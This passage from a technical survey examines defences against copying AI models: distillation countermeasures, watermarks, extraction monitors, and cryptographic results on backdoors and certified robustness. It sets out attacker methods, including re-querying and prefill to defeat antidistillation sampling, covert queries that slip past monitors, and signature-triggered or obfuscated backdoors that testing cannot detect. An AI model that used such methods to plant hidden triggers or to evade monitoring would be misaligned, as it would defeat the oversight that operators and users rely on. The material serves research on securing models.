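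In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' tests, sending more queries did not reliably improve the copies. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, copies made with the simplest method, which trains on the target's replies, stayed about as accurate, while those made with Model Leeching and QEDKS became less accurate. The surrogate was already a trained assistant, so it may have had little left to learn from a mixed set of ordinary questions. We can infer little from this result about a company that sends millions of prompts about one skill its model lacks.

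### Altering or shortening the answers

The three agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious use, share what they find, and "subtly alter" the answers they send to suspected distillers. Jiang tested several ways of altering or shortening answers. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests). Jiang then applied one defence at a time to these answers and trained a new student on each altered set.

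The last column of the table shows how much worse the teacher performs for honest users when the defence is running, measured as the average drop in its own scores on the three tests.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Loss for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | |
| A second model freely rephrases every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
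| Wrong answers replace 30% of answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers stop after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed, only the result returned | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Most of the differences in the student's scores are too small to mean anything. The mathematics test has 500 problems, so chance can easily move a score by two points. On the programming test, the difference between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems out of 164.

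Rephrasing had the worst trade-off. It did not reduce what the student learned because, according to Jiang, a correct answer still teaches the same thing when reworded. The second model also often broke working code while rewriting it, which lowered the teacher's programming score by up to 12% for honest users.

Deliberate mistakes harmed customers more than they harmed the student. When 30% of replies contained wrong answers, the teacher's mathematics score fell by 23.5%, while the student's fell by about one point. If a provider altered only the answers to suspected distillers, as the agencies suggest, most honest customers would never notice. But the defence barely harmed the student even though all its training data came through it. Jiang's attacker also did not try to filter out bad answers, whereas the agencies allege that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect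 to spot such countermeasures.

Removing the reasoning was the only defence in the table that clearly worked, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming was unaffected because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

Nearly all of the loss in accuracy from this defence comes from mathematics, where the teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is odd, because deleting a derivation should not change its result, so a user who receives only the result should still get the right answer about 78% of the time. Jiang attributes the drop to the lost reasoning, but the step that deleted the reasoning may also have deleted or garbled many of the results. In that case, the student trained on damaged answers, and a careful version of the defence would reduce accuracy less for honest users but might also protect the teacher less.

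The study also has no score for the student before training. If the student could already solve about 68% of the mathematics problems, training on the undefended answers did not improve its mathematics, and the other defences had no improvement to prevent. Jiang does mention that the untrained student did substantially better than 31.4%. An attacker who noticed the drop would discard the mathematics answers and keep the original model, so the defence would prevent an improvement but would not leave the attacker with a worse model.

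### Antidistillation sampling

A subtler defence is to keep answers useful to people while making them bad to learn from. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it computes. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student model trained on the text. The provider does not know the attacker's student, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It estimates the harm from each token by changing the stand-in's weights slightly and measuring how the stand-in's predictions change.

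A setting called λ controls how strongly the defence favours harmful tokens. In the original tests, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20% lowered the student's by about 40%. Honest users therefore lose a lot of accuracy, though less than the copier does.

In the original tests, the attacker asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues repeated the tests with the same models and the same 5,231 school mathematics problems, but with attackers who reacted to the defence. They considered only settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, since few customers would pay for a worse model.

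Their simplest attacker noticed that the defended answers often repeat themselves, and deleted the repetitions before training the student. This requires no extra queries or knowledge of the defence, yet it significantly raised the student's accuracy. In the original tests, training on the defended answers at the stronger settings had made the student worse than not training it. After the repetitions were deleted, training improved the student at every setting tested.

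The next attacker could also ask again when an answer was wrong, up to two more times per problem. At the three weakest settings of the defence, with twice as many queries as problems, the student did almost as well as one trained on undefended answers.

Libon and colleagues argue that a defence must allow for at least this much repeated querying, because honest customers will also ask again when they get a wrong answer. If the defended teacher solves each problem with a probability of 70%, for example, a customer needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, tries to get a right answer, which comes to about 7,500 queries for 5,231 problems. An attacker who sends that many queries is asking no more often than a customer who wants correct answers. A stronger setting makes honest customers ask more often, so an attacker can also send more queries without standing out. At the stronger settings,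 sending as many queries as an honest customer would need was enough to undo nearly all of the defence's effect.

Finally, the researchers let the attacker choose the first word of each reply, which some services allow through a feature called prefill. Starting every reply with "First" raised the student's accuracy by about a further five percentage points. With prefill and larger query budgets, the defence had almost no effect at any setting.

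The attackers who asked again could tell which answers were wrong because school mathematics problems come with an answer key. Real distillers may not have this advantage. They can check code by running it, but they can't check essays or legal advice in a similar way. They can still delete repetitions without an answer key.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that the defence's effectiveness also depends on the attacker's copying method. It made copies trained with QEDKS worse but had little effect on copies made with two other methods, one of which was plain training on the replies. A provider cannot choose the attacker's method, so the result for the least affected method is the safest guide to how much protection the defence gives.

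### Recognising distillers by their queries

A provider can also try to spot distillers before answering them. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks innocent on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's totals for the February campaigns average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so counting each account's queries separately would miss most of the distillers' accounts.

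Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three detectors that compare batches of 50 queries with ordinary traffic. Two of them detected QEDKS, which generates its 1,000 queries by expanding three starting questions through templates and follow-ups. None did well against an attack that simply trained a model on the replies, because its queries were sampled from real users' requests and public test questions. The detectors recognised prompts written in an unusual way, which an attacker with a supply of ordinary prompts can avoid.

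The researchers set the detectors' thresholds so that about one in twenty batches of ordinary traffic would set off an alarm, which is too many for automatic bans.

### Withholding the reasoning

Jiang's results in mathematics suggest that student models learn a lot from written reasoning, and providers now restrict access to it. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI shows customers only summaries of what its o-series models write before they answer, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. A summary leaves the final answer intact, so it harms most customers much less than Jiang's crude removal did, but customers can no longer check the full reasoning for mistakes.

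Providers have also withdrawn features that helped people copy their models. Many no longer return token probabilities, and Anthropic removed prefill from Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. Honest developers also used these features, and benchmarks of answer quality do not measure their loss.

In March 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. Libon and colleagues report that it revealed two defences against distillation. The service summarised some of the model's reasoning, and it silently added made-up tool definitions to requests, presumably to spoil the data of anyone collecting the results. The leak does little to weaken the summaries, because distillers still can't recover the original text from them. The made-up tool definitions are much less effective once distillers know what to delete.

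In October 2026 Reuters and the Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had cut distillation of Claude by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times published the Reuters report as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and The Tribune published ANI's as *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Both agencies took the figure from Anthropic's own announcement, and neither report mentions an outside check.

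Anthropic claimed less than the headlines suggest. It said that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning, a reduction of 90% to 99%. They can still train on Claude's ordinary answers, and in Jiang's test a student model trained without the teacher's reasoning learned programming just as well. Anthropic's estimate also leaves out extraction it doesn't recognise, including by any distillers who have found a way to look like ordinary customers.

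According to ANI, the new system controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalises persistent offenders with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic compared the system's strength to that of its safeguards against Claude helping to build biological weapons. It also said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and that Z.ai had tried to copy Claude's abilities while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

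Anthropic said the classifier's false positive rate was below 0.1%. That is far lower than one in twenty, but if the rate applies to single requests, a service that handles 100 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. The company also acknowledged that it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

Anthropic says on a support page that it encrypts Claude's reasoning and no longer accepts some edits to earlier parts of a conversation. Software that makes such edits can keep working for now by dropping the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which raises the developer's bill.

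### Watermarks

A watermark leaves a statistical trace in a model's answers that the owner hopes to find later in a copy of the model, but it does not prevent the copying.

One common kind of watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, depends on a secret key. Before the model writes each token, the software uses the key and the previous few tokens to mark part of the vocabulary as favoured, then adds a fixed amount to those tokens' scores. Liu, Zhao and colleagues marked a quarter of the vocabulary and added 2, which multiplies the odds of a favoured token by e², or about 7.4. If the favoured tokens had a combined probability of 25%, it rises to 71%. The effect is smaller where only one token makes sense, so the text still reads normally.

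Text from any other source should contain about 250 favoured tokens in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 14. A student trained on watermarked answers may pick up a slight preference for the same tokens. If it writes 300 of them in 1,000, the probability of a count that high by chance is under one in a thousand, and the owner has evidence of copying. The key is also a secret in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the owner can replace it without retraining the model.

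In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' tests, though, the trace often didn't carry over to the copy. They compared students trained on marked and unmarked answers, using three kinds of watermark and several methods of copying. One watermark often left no trace. Another showed up most clearly in copies made with QEDKS. The third, which favours certain tokens, sometimes gave a stronger signal in students trained on unmarked answers than in those trained on marked ones. Each student had seen only 1,000 answers, and a trace might be easier to find in a model trained on millions, so the tests may underestimate how well watermarks would reveal large copying campaigns.

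An attacker who suspects a watermark can rewrite the answers before training on them. In tests, paraphrasing the answers weakened the trace of the favoured-token watermark, as did translating them into French and back, but the copied models also got worse.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy of the copy | Resemblance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Watermarked, then paraphrased | 56.05% | 0.173 |
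| Watermarked, then translated into French and back | 48.62% | 0.088 |

An attacker who only wants a capable model would probably accept the two-point loss from paraphrasing. The loss is greater for one who wants a surrogate that behaves like the target, because paraphrasing more than halved the resemblance.

The researchers also tested DuFFin, which needs no watermark. It puts the same questions to the suspect model and to the original and checks how well their answers agree. DuFFin did not consistently give higher scores to copies than to unrelated models, so a provider that relied on it could miss a copy or accuse a developer who had never queried its model.

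## What a proof of secrecy would have to assume and show

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Cryptographers address this by proving a reduction. They define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, then prove that anyone who could do it efficiently could also solve a mathematical problem that people have long failed to solve. To prove something similar about a hidden model, an operator would first have to define what secrecy is supposed to prevent.

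### Two numbers to bound

Let S(q) be the share of images for which the best efficient attacker with q queries can find an adversarial example within some limit on changes. A natural guarantee of secrecy is that the queries barely help:

S(q) − S(0) ≤ δ

where δ is small, say two percentage points.

A classifier can meet this condition and still be easy to attack. Fenaux and colleagues used the LGV attack on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers without querying them, and reached an average error of 98.43%. Queries could add at most 1.57 points against a classifier like these, so the guarantee would hold because the attacker can already cause nearly the maximum error without them.

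A useful guarantee also needs a limit on the success rate of attackers who send no queries, S(0) ≤ α. An attacker with q queries then succeeds on at most a fraction α + δ of the images. Hiding the model can lower δ but not α, because α is already the limit for attackers who have seen nothing of the model. The operator can get a small α only by training a classifier that withstands transferred attacks.

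The definition must also specify what the attacker knows beforehand, what each answer contains and how much computation counts as efficient. It must require the answers to stay accurate, because otherwise an operator could satisfy it by answering at random.

Cipher designers can also lengthen the key. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it, so they can make an attacker's chances as small as they like. A classifier's operator can add weights, but no theorem establishes how much harder this makes the classifier to imitate or fool.

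### A secret that 128 questions reveal

A parity function shows how much an attacker can gain by choosing the inputs. The function has a hidden 128-bit key. Given a 128-bit input, it counts the positions where both the input and the key have a 1, and returns 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. An attacker who sends an input with a single 1 in the fifth position gets back the fifth bit of the key. Doing this for every position reveals the whole key in 128 queries, although there are 2^128 possible keys.

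Random inputs work almost as well if the answers are always right. Each answer gives a linear equation in the bits of the key, and 128 independent equations determine the key.

Now suppose the attacker cannot choose the inputs and 10% of the answers are wrong. The usual way to solve linear equations is to add them together to isolate each unknown, but this also adds up the errors. A sum of 20 such equations is wrong 49.4% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. Recovering the key from random inputs and noisy answers is called learning parity with noise. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) gives a standard form of the assumption that this is hard: no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, recovers a random key with constant probability once the key is long enough. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem,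 and the Statistical Query Model* gives an algorithm that takes slightly less than exponential time, which is still far too slow for long keys.

The assumption concerns long keys, and a 128-bit key with 10% noise is too short. About one in 720,000 sets of 128 equations contains no errors. An attacker with an ordinary computer could keep drawing sets, solving each one and testing the result against further answers.

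An attacker who can choose the inputs has a much easier task. If the errors are fresh each time, the attacker can ask each of the 128 questions 15 times and take the majority answer. These 1,920 queries give the whole key with a probability above 99%. If the operator instead fixes the error for each input, repeating a question is useless, but the attacker can send many random pairs of inputs that differ only in the fifth place. Apart from errors, the two answers in a pair differ exactly when the fifth bit of the key is 1.

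Customers of a prediction service choose their own inputs, which makes the model easier to copy than if the inputs were chosen for them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) formalizes this by treating extraction as active learning, in which a learner picks the inputs to be labelled. It uses active-learning algorithms to copy both linear and non-linear classifiers using only the labels returned. It concludes that an operator might have to accept lower accuracy to prevent extraction.

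### Counting the bits in each answer

A limit that holds for every attacker, however much computing they have, comes from the amount of information in the answers. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), use a standard inequality to bound the number of queries N needed to identify one of K equally likely secrets:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂K − 1) / I

Here ε is the permitted probability of error and I is the average number of bits each answer reveals about the secret. For the parity function, log₂K is 128 and a correct answer reveals at most one bit. With ε close to zero, the attacker therefore needs about 127 queries, one fewer than the simple attack uses. If 10% of answers are wrong, each reveals at most 0.53 bits and the minimum rises to about 239.

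This bound can mislead an operator, because attackers can fool a model without recovering all its weights. If each of the 7,850 weights in the Amazon digit model were an arbitrary 32-bit number, identifying them all from hard labels would take more than 75,000 queries. Papernot and colleagues needed 800 queries to fool the model on 96% of altered digits.

Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler bound, log₂(1/ε)/I, for secrets of any kind, including a single yes or no. This bound cannot be right in general. If the secret is a yes or no, one truthful answer reveals one bit, which is the whole secret, but the formula would require seven queries for an error of 1%.

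Their experiments still show that an operator can slow some attacks by withholding token scores and reasoning, though they do not rule out faster attacks. The attacks, on seven language models, aimed to extract hidden instructions, get harmful answers or restore text that the model had been made to forget. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information in each reply. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the scores for each token, and a few dozen when they could see the model's full reasoning.

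### A model that was learned can be learned again

Cryptographers have functions that resist chosen queries. A pseudorandom function combines a random key with an input to produce an output that no efficient attacker can tell from random bits, even after choosing many inputs and seeing the results. Seeing the outputs for a million inputs would not help the attacker predict the output for a new one.

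But a pseudorandom function is a poor model for a classifier, because nobody without the key can learn it from examples. The operator obtained the classifier by training on labelled photographs, and training would have failed if the right labels had looked random.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns this observation into a theorem about backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave on inputs with a secret trigger. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by adding m labelled examples of the rule to the training data. The training procedure then learns the rule from those examples. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn the rule about as accurately as the attacker's model did. So if the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from examples, the attacker's training could not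 have taught it to the model.

The same reasoning applies to an honest classifier. An outsider with the same kind of labelled data and the same training method can expect to train a classifier of similar accuracy. If two classifiers are each wrong on 6% of photographs, they must agree on at least 88%. The outsider may not be able to afford the data or the computing, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models, but an attacker with a larger budget can overcome it.

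This argument concerns ordinary inputs, so it does not prove that the two classifiers share adversarial examples. The evidence that they do is the measured transfer of adversarial examples between models.

### Can an operator prove that monitoring works?

Some operators let customers send any input but monitor their queries for signs of model extraction. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), by Ari Karchmer, defines two properties such a monitor would need. Completeness means that honest customers can use the model freely, and soundness means that the monitor catches attackers and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

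Karchmer describes the simple security argument behind earlier work. Suppose honest customers send inputs drawn at random from some distribution, and the monitor blocks anyone whose queries look different. To avoid being blocked, an attacker has to send queries that look like the customers' inputs. If no efficient algorithm can learn the model from random inputs and their labels, the attacker should learn nothing useful. The operator would then have a proof of security based on the hardness of learning.

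The weak step is assuming that random-looking queries are no more useful than random ones. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows how to hide chosen queries among random-looking ones. Its motivating example is a biologist who must run experiments in a public laboratory without revealing what they are trying to find out. An observer sees every query and answer but should learn nothing beyond what some random examples would have shown. Formally, an efficient program with access only to random examples must be able to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one.

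Their method hides each query behind a mask. For a parity function, it works roughly as follows:

1. The learner collects random inputs and their answers.
2. The learner takes the input they really want to ask about, such as the one with a single 1 in the fifth place, and adds a secret selection of the random inputs to it, bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.
3. The learner flips a few bits of the result at random and sends it as a query.
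4. The learner subtracts the known answers for the inputs they added.

The parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, so the learner gets the right answer unless the flipped bits line up with an odd number of 1s in the key. If a 128-bit key has eleven 1s and the learner flips each bit with probability 9%, the answer is right about 56% of the time. A majority vote over 400 masks is right about 99% of the time.

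The observer does not know which inputs the learner added. Working that out from the masked query is an instance of learning parity with noise, so if that problem is hard, the query looks like 128 coin flips. (This simplified version leaves out the errors in the function's own answers. The theorem needs them, because without them an observer could work out the key from the random examples in step 1.)

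Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees of polynomial size, under a stronger assumption that rules out some subexponential-time algorithms. Karchmer then applied it to monitors and showed that, if the stronger assumption holds, no efficient monitor that meets a basic form of completeness can be sound for every model that such a tree can compute. The attacker can fix all the queries in advance and does not need to know how the monitor works.

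The theorem rules out a general proof that monitoring secures any model that is hard to learn from random examples. It does not prove that attackers can get past the monitors on image or language services. The masked queries look like random bits, and a monitor built for photographs would reject them as static. The theorem also applies to decision trees and does not cover deep networks.

The security argument works only if the model is hard to learn from honest-looking queries. Image classifiers also fail this condition. Shi and colleagues trained good copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary-looking pictures.

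### Adding noise to the answers

An operator can also alter the answers. In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) measure the harm this does to honest customers by the average squared difference between the true and altered answers. They measure privacy by the expected error of the best copy an attacker can make, in the worst case over a class of possible models. Defences can then be compared fairly by fixing the harm to customers and seeing which defence leaves attackers with the worst copy.

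The table shows the results of their formulas for a model with two inputs that varies smoothly, when the attacker sends a million random queries and predicts each new answer from the answers to the nearest queries. Both noisy defences give honest customers answers with a squared error of 0.01. The figures ignore constant factors.

| What the operator adds to each answer | Squared error of the attacker's copy |
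|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000001 |
| Independent random noise | 0.0001 |
| The same constant every time | 0.01 |

Independent noise gives little protection because attackers can average it away. For a linear model with 785 unknowns, an attacker who sends 78,500 noisy queries gets a copy whose squared error is about a hundredth of the noise customers see in each answer. A constant shift doesn't average out. Wang and colleagues prove that, against this kind of attacker, no defence that adds the same amount of error to customers' answers can do better by more than a constant factor.

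The constant shift doesn't stop an attacker who wants adversarial examples, though. Adding the same number to every score leaves the gradient unchanged, so the attacker's copy is sensitive in the same directions as the original. A defence that is optimal by the measure of model privacy can therefore be useless against evasion.

Wang and colleagues do better against an attacker who fits polynomials. Their Order Disguise defence computes its noise from the queries and leads the attacker to choose a polynomial whose degree is much too high, so the copy predicts badly. The copy's error can then grow without limit relative to the harm to customers. The proof depends on the attacker using that method. An attacker who knew about the defence could avoid high degrees, which would limit the extra error to about the size of the noise.

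The researchers propose defending against an attacker whose method is unknown with noise that stays correlated over long runs of queries, because it averages out much more slowly than independent noise. The proof assumes that attackers and honest customers both send random batches of inputs from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who pick the most informative inputs.

The earlier *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) shows that a defence can degrade the service for honest customers about as much as it degrades an attacker's copy. It analyses a service that answers some inputs with a coin flip. If the service does this on 10% of inputs, it is wrong on 5%. An attacker who trains a copy by minimising its errors on the service's answers also ends up wrong on about 5%.

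### What obfuscation could hide

Some operators have to hand over the model itself, for example inside a phone or a camera. They might hope to scramble the model's code so thoroughly that the device's owner can run it but learn nothing from reading it. Cryptographers call this program obfuscation.

An ideal obfuscator would scramble a program so that anyone who has it could learn only what they could learn by querying it. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for all programs. Even where it is possible, it only reduces white-box access to black-box access. The owner of the device can still train a surrogate on the answers or attack the model using only its output labels. They can also run the program as often as they like, so the operator loses the query limits and monitoring that a hosted service allows.

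A weaker form called indistinguishability obfuscation exists if certain well-studied assumptions hold. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. This could hide which of two equivalent sets of weights a network uses, but it would not hide the network's behaviour, which is what attackers exploit.

### A secret that does have a proof

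Cryptography can protect secrets inside a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone paid to train a classifier can add a backdoor that the customer cannot find by testing.

Their first construction uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature for any message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In a 784-pixel digit image, for example, the lowest bits of the pixels can hold a standard 512-bit signature of the rest of the image. The backdoored classifier checks whether these bits contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves as before.

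The trainer can turn any image into a trigger by changing each pixel's brightness by at most one level. Anyone without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who read the code would notice the signature check but still couldn't make a trigger, because the code contains only the public key. Only the signing key has to stay secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and no one can learn anything about it by studying handwritten digits.

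The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to models that compute many random features of the input and then learn from those features. The trainer draws the random numbers from a source altered to contain a hidden pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from ones drawn without the pattern.

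Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), asked whether a defender could recognise a trigger, meaning an input that activates a backdoor. In their game, the attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces a second function that differs from the first on that trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which pair it received.

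If the functions belong to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, the defender can usually detect a backdoor by training new functions on the suspect function's answers to random inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will rarely show up in those answers, so the new functions will mostly give the original answer on the trigger, and their disagreement with the suspect function reveals the attack.

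For general programs of polynomial size, the defender can do no better than guess if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. (A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.) The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To plant the backdoor, they alter its key so that it reveals nothing about the value at the trigger, write the opposite value for the trigger into the program, and obfuscate the result. The defender cannot tell that the value is wrong, because the correct value looks like a random bit to anyone without the original key.

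These secrets get into the model through its code, its weights or the randomness used in training. Kaneko proves that labelled examples alone cannot put them there, and tests this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the backdoor's key was one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when recovering the key was as hard as a problem used in cryptography.

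None of these constructions protects the underlying classifier. The signature hides the triggers the trainer added, but the classifier's ordinary adversarial examples are still as easy to find as before.

### Signed inputs and scrambled pixels

Signatures can also protect a classifier, though only on tasks designed for the purpose. In 2020 Garg and colleagues built learning tasks for which adversarial examples exist, but no efficient attacker can find them without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. Each genuine input comes with a signature, which the classifier uses to detect tampering. An attacker who alters the input would have to forge a new signature, even if the classifier's weights are public.

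The proof assumes that someone trustworthy signs the inputs before an attacker can tamper with them. A bank could perhaps arrange this for photographs taken by its own sealed cameras. But no one signs the view of a road sign before it reaches a camera, and a spam filter has to judge messages from senders it has no reason to trust.

Taran and colleagues, among others, proposed secret-key defences that transform the input with a key before classifying it. These defences have experimental support but no comparable proof. A large number of possible keys does not prove them secure, because an attacker may not need the key at all.

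The 3-versus-7 classifier shows why. Suppose the operator shuffles the 784 pixels in a secret order and trains the linear classifier on the shuffled digits. There are more than 2^6,000 possible orders, but training treats all pixels alike, so each pixel gets the same weight it would have had without the shuffle, only in a different position. The keyed classifier is therefore the same function of the original image as the unkeyed one, and an attacker who trains a surrogate on ordinary digits gets the right signs for the weights without guessing the order. Shuffling does change what a convolutional network learns, since such networks rely on neighbouring pixels, so a key might help there. Adaptive attacks would be needed to test how much.

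### Tasks on which every model is vulnerable

For some tasks, even the best classifier cannot make S(0) small. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learning task allows at least one of the following, within certain limits on each side's computing power:

- **A watermark.** The owner can train an accurate classifier and prepare ordinary-looking test inputs that a thief who has the classifier will often get wrong.
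- **A defence.** The owner can train an accurate classifier that either answers an attacker's inputs mostly correctly or recognises that it is under attack.
- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can produce ordinary-looking inputs that cause too many errors in every model that a defender with similar computing power could train.

The proof sets up a game between someone who plants watermarks and someone who tries to answer the test inputs correctly anyway. If the second player usually wins, the classifier's owner can use that player's method as a defence, running it on each incoming batch of inputs and raising an alarm if its answers differ too often from the classifier's. If the first player usually wins, the result is either a watermark or a transferable attack.

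Where a defence exists under the theorem's assumptions, the defender may need about T² steps of computing against an attacker who uses T. Defending against an attack that takes a billion steps could then require a billion billion. The theorem guarantees one of the three only for some input sizes, not for every large one.

An attack can succeed without any knowledge of the target, as an example with encrypted inputs shows. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the examples are plain, and the other half are encrypted in a way that lets anyone compute on them without decrypting them. Answers to the encrypted examples must also be encrypted. The attacker learns the line's approximate position from plain examples, then encrypts a point very close to it. The defender cannot tell this point from any other encrypted point.

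Suppose the attacker knows the line's position to within 1%, while the defender has used far more computing and is wrong on only 0.1% of all points. Nearly all the defender's mistakes lie close to the line, where the attacker picks points, so about 10% of the attacker's encrypted points fool the defender. The attacker sends plain random points half the time to match the usual mixture, which lowers the defender's error rate to about 5%, still fifty times its normal rate.

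Głuch and colleagues note that this example falls slightly outside their main theorem, because an encrypted answer has many valid forms. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack must involve a cryptographic kind of computational hardness. Their attacks are inputs that look ordinary but need not be small changes to a given image, so the theorem does not explain the transfer measured on photographs.

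Hiding the classifier makes no difference if the task allows a defence or a transferable attack. The definition of a defence gives the attacker the classifier's weights, so a defence that meets it does not depend on secrecy. A transferable attack never uses the target classifier, so secrecy cannot stop it. Secrecy could matter only for a task that allows neither, and such a task must allow a watermark.

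### Randomised smoothing needs no secret

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee for images that holds against an attacker who knows everything about the model. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise on each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has a probability of at least p, no change with a straight-line distance below

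R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16.

The formula is easiest to understand for a classifier with a flat boundary. If noise pushes the image across the boundary 1% of the time, the image is 2.326 standard deviations from it, a distance of 1.16. An attacker has to move the image that far before half of the noisy copies fall on the other side and the most common answer can change. The proof shows that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

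If an image has such a certificate, an attacker who stays within the radius gains nothing from queries or the weights. The noise is fresh each time, so there is no key to steal. Smoothing can also disable some planted backdoors. Christiano and colleagues report that Goldwasser and colleagues used a similar method to remove backdoors from models that satisfy a smoothness assumption.

The guarantee requires extra computing because the operator has to estimate p by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. The table gives the smallest number of runs that can establish each value of p with 99.9% confidence. That number is enough only if every run gives the same answer.

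| p | Certified radius with σ = 0.5 | Runs of the classifier per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 6,905 |
| 0.9999 | 1.86 | 69,075 |

More noise would increase the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. A standard deviation of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, and a classifier working with that much noise makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change, so it doesn't help if the answer was wrong to begin with.

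Certified accuracy has improved, but the certified distances remain short. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet photographs for changes up to a distance of 0.5. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before classifying. A change of distance 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level. The limit of 4/255 in the ImageNet transfer tests allows a distance of about 6, twelve times as large.
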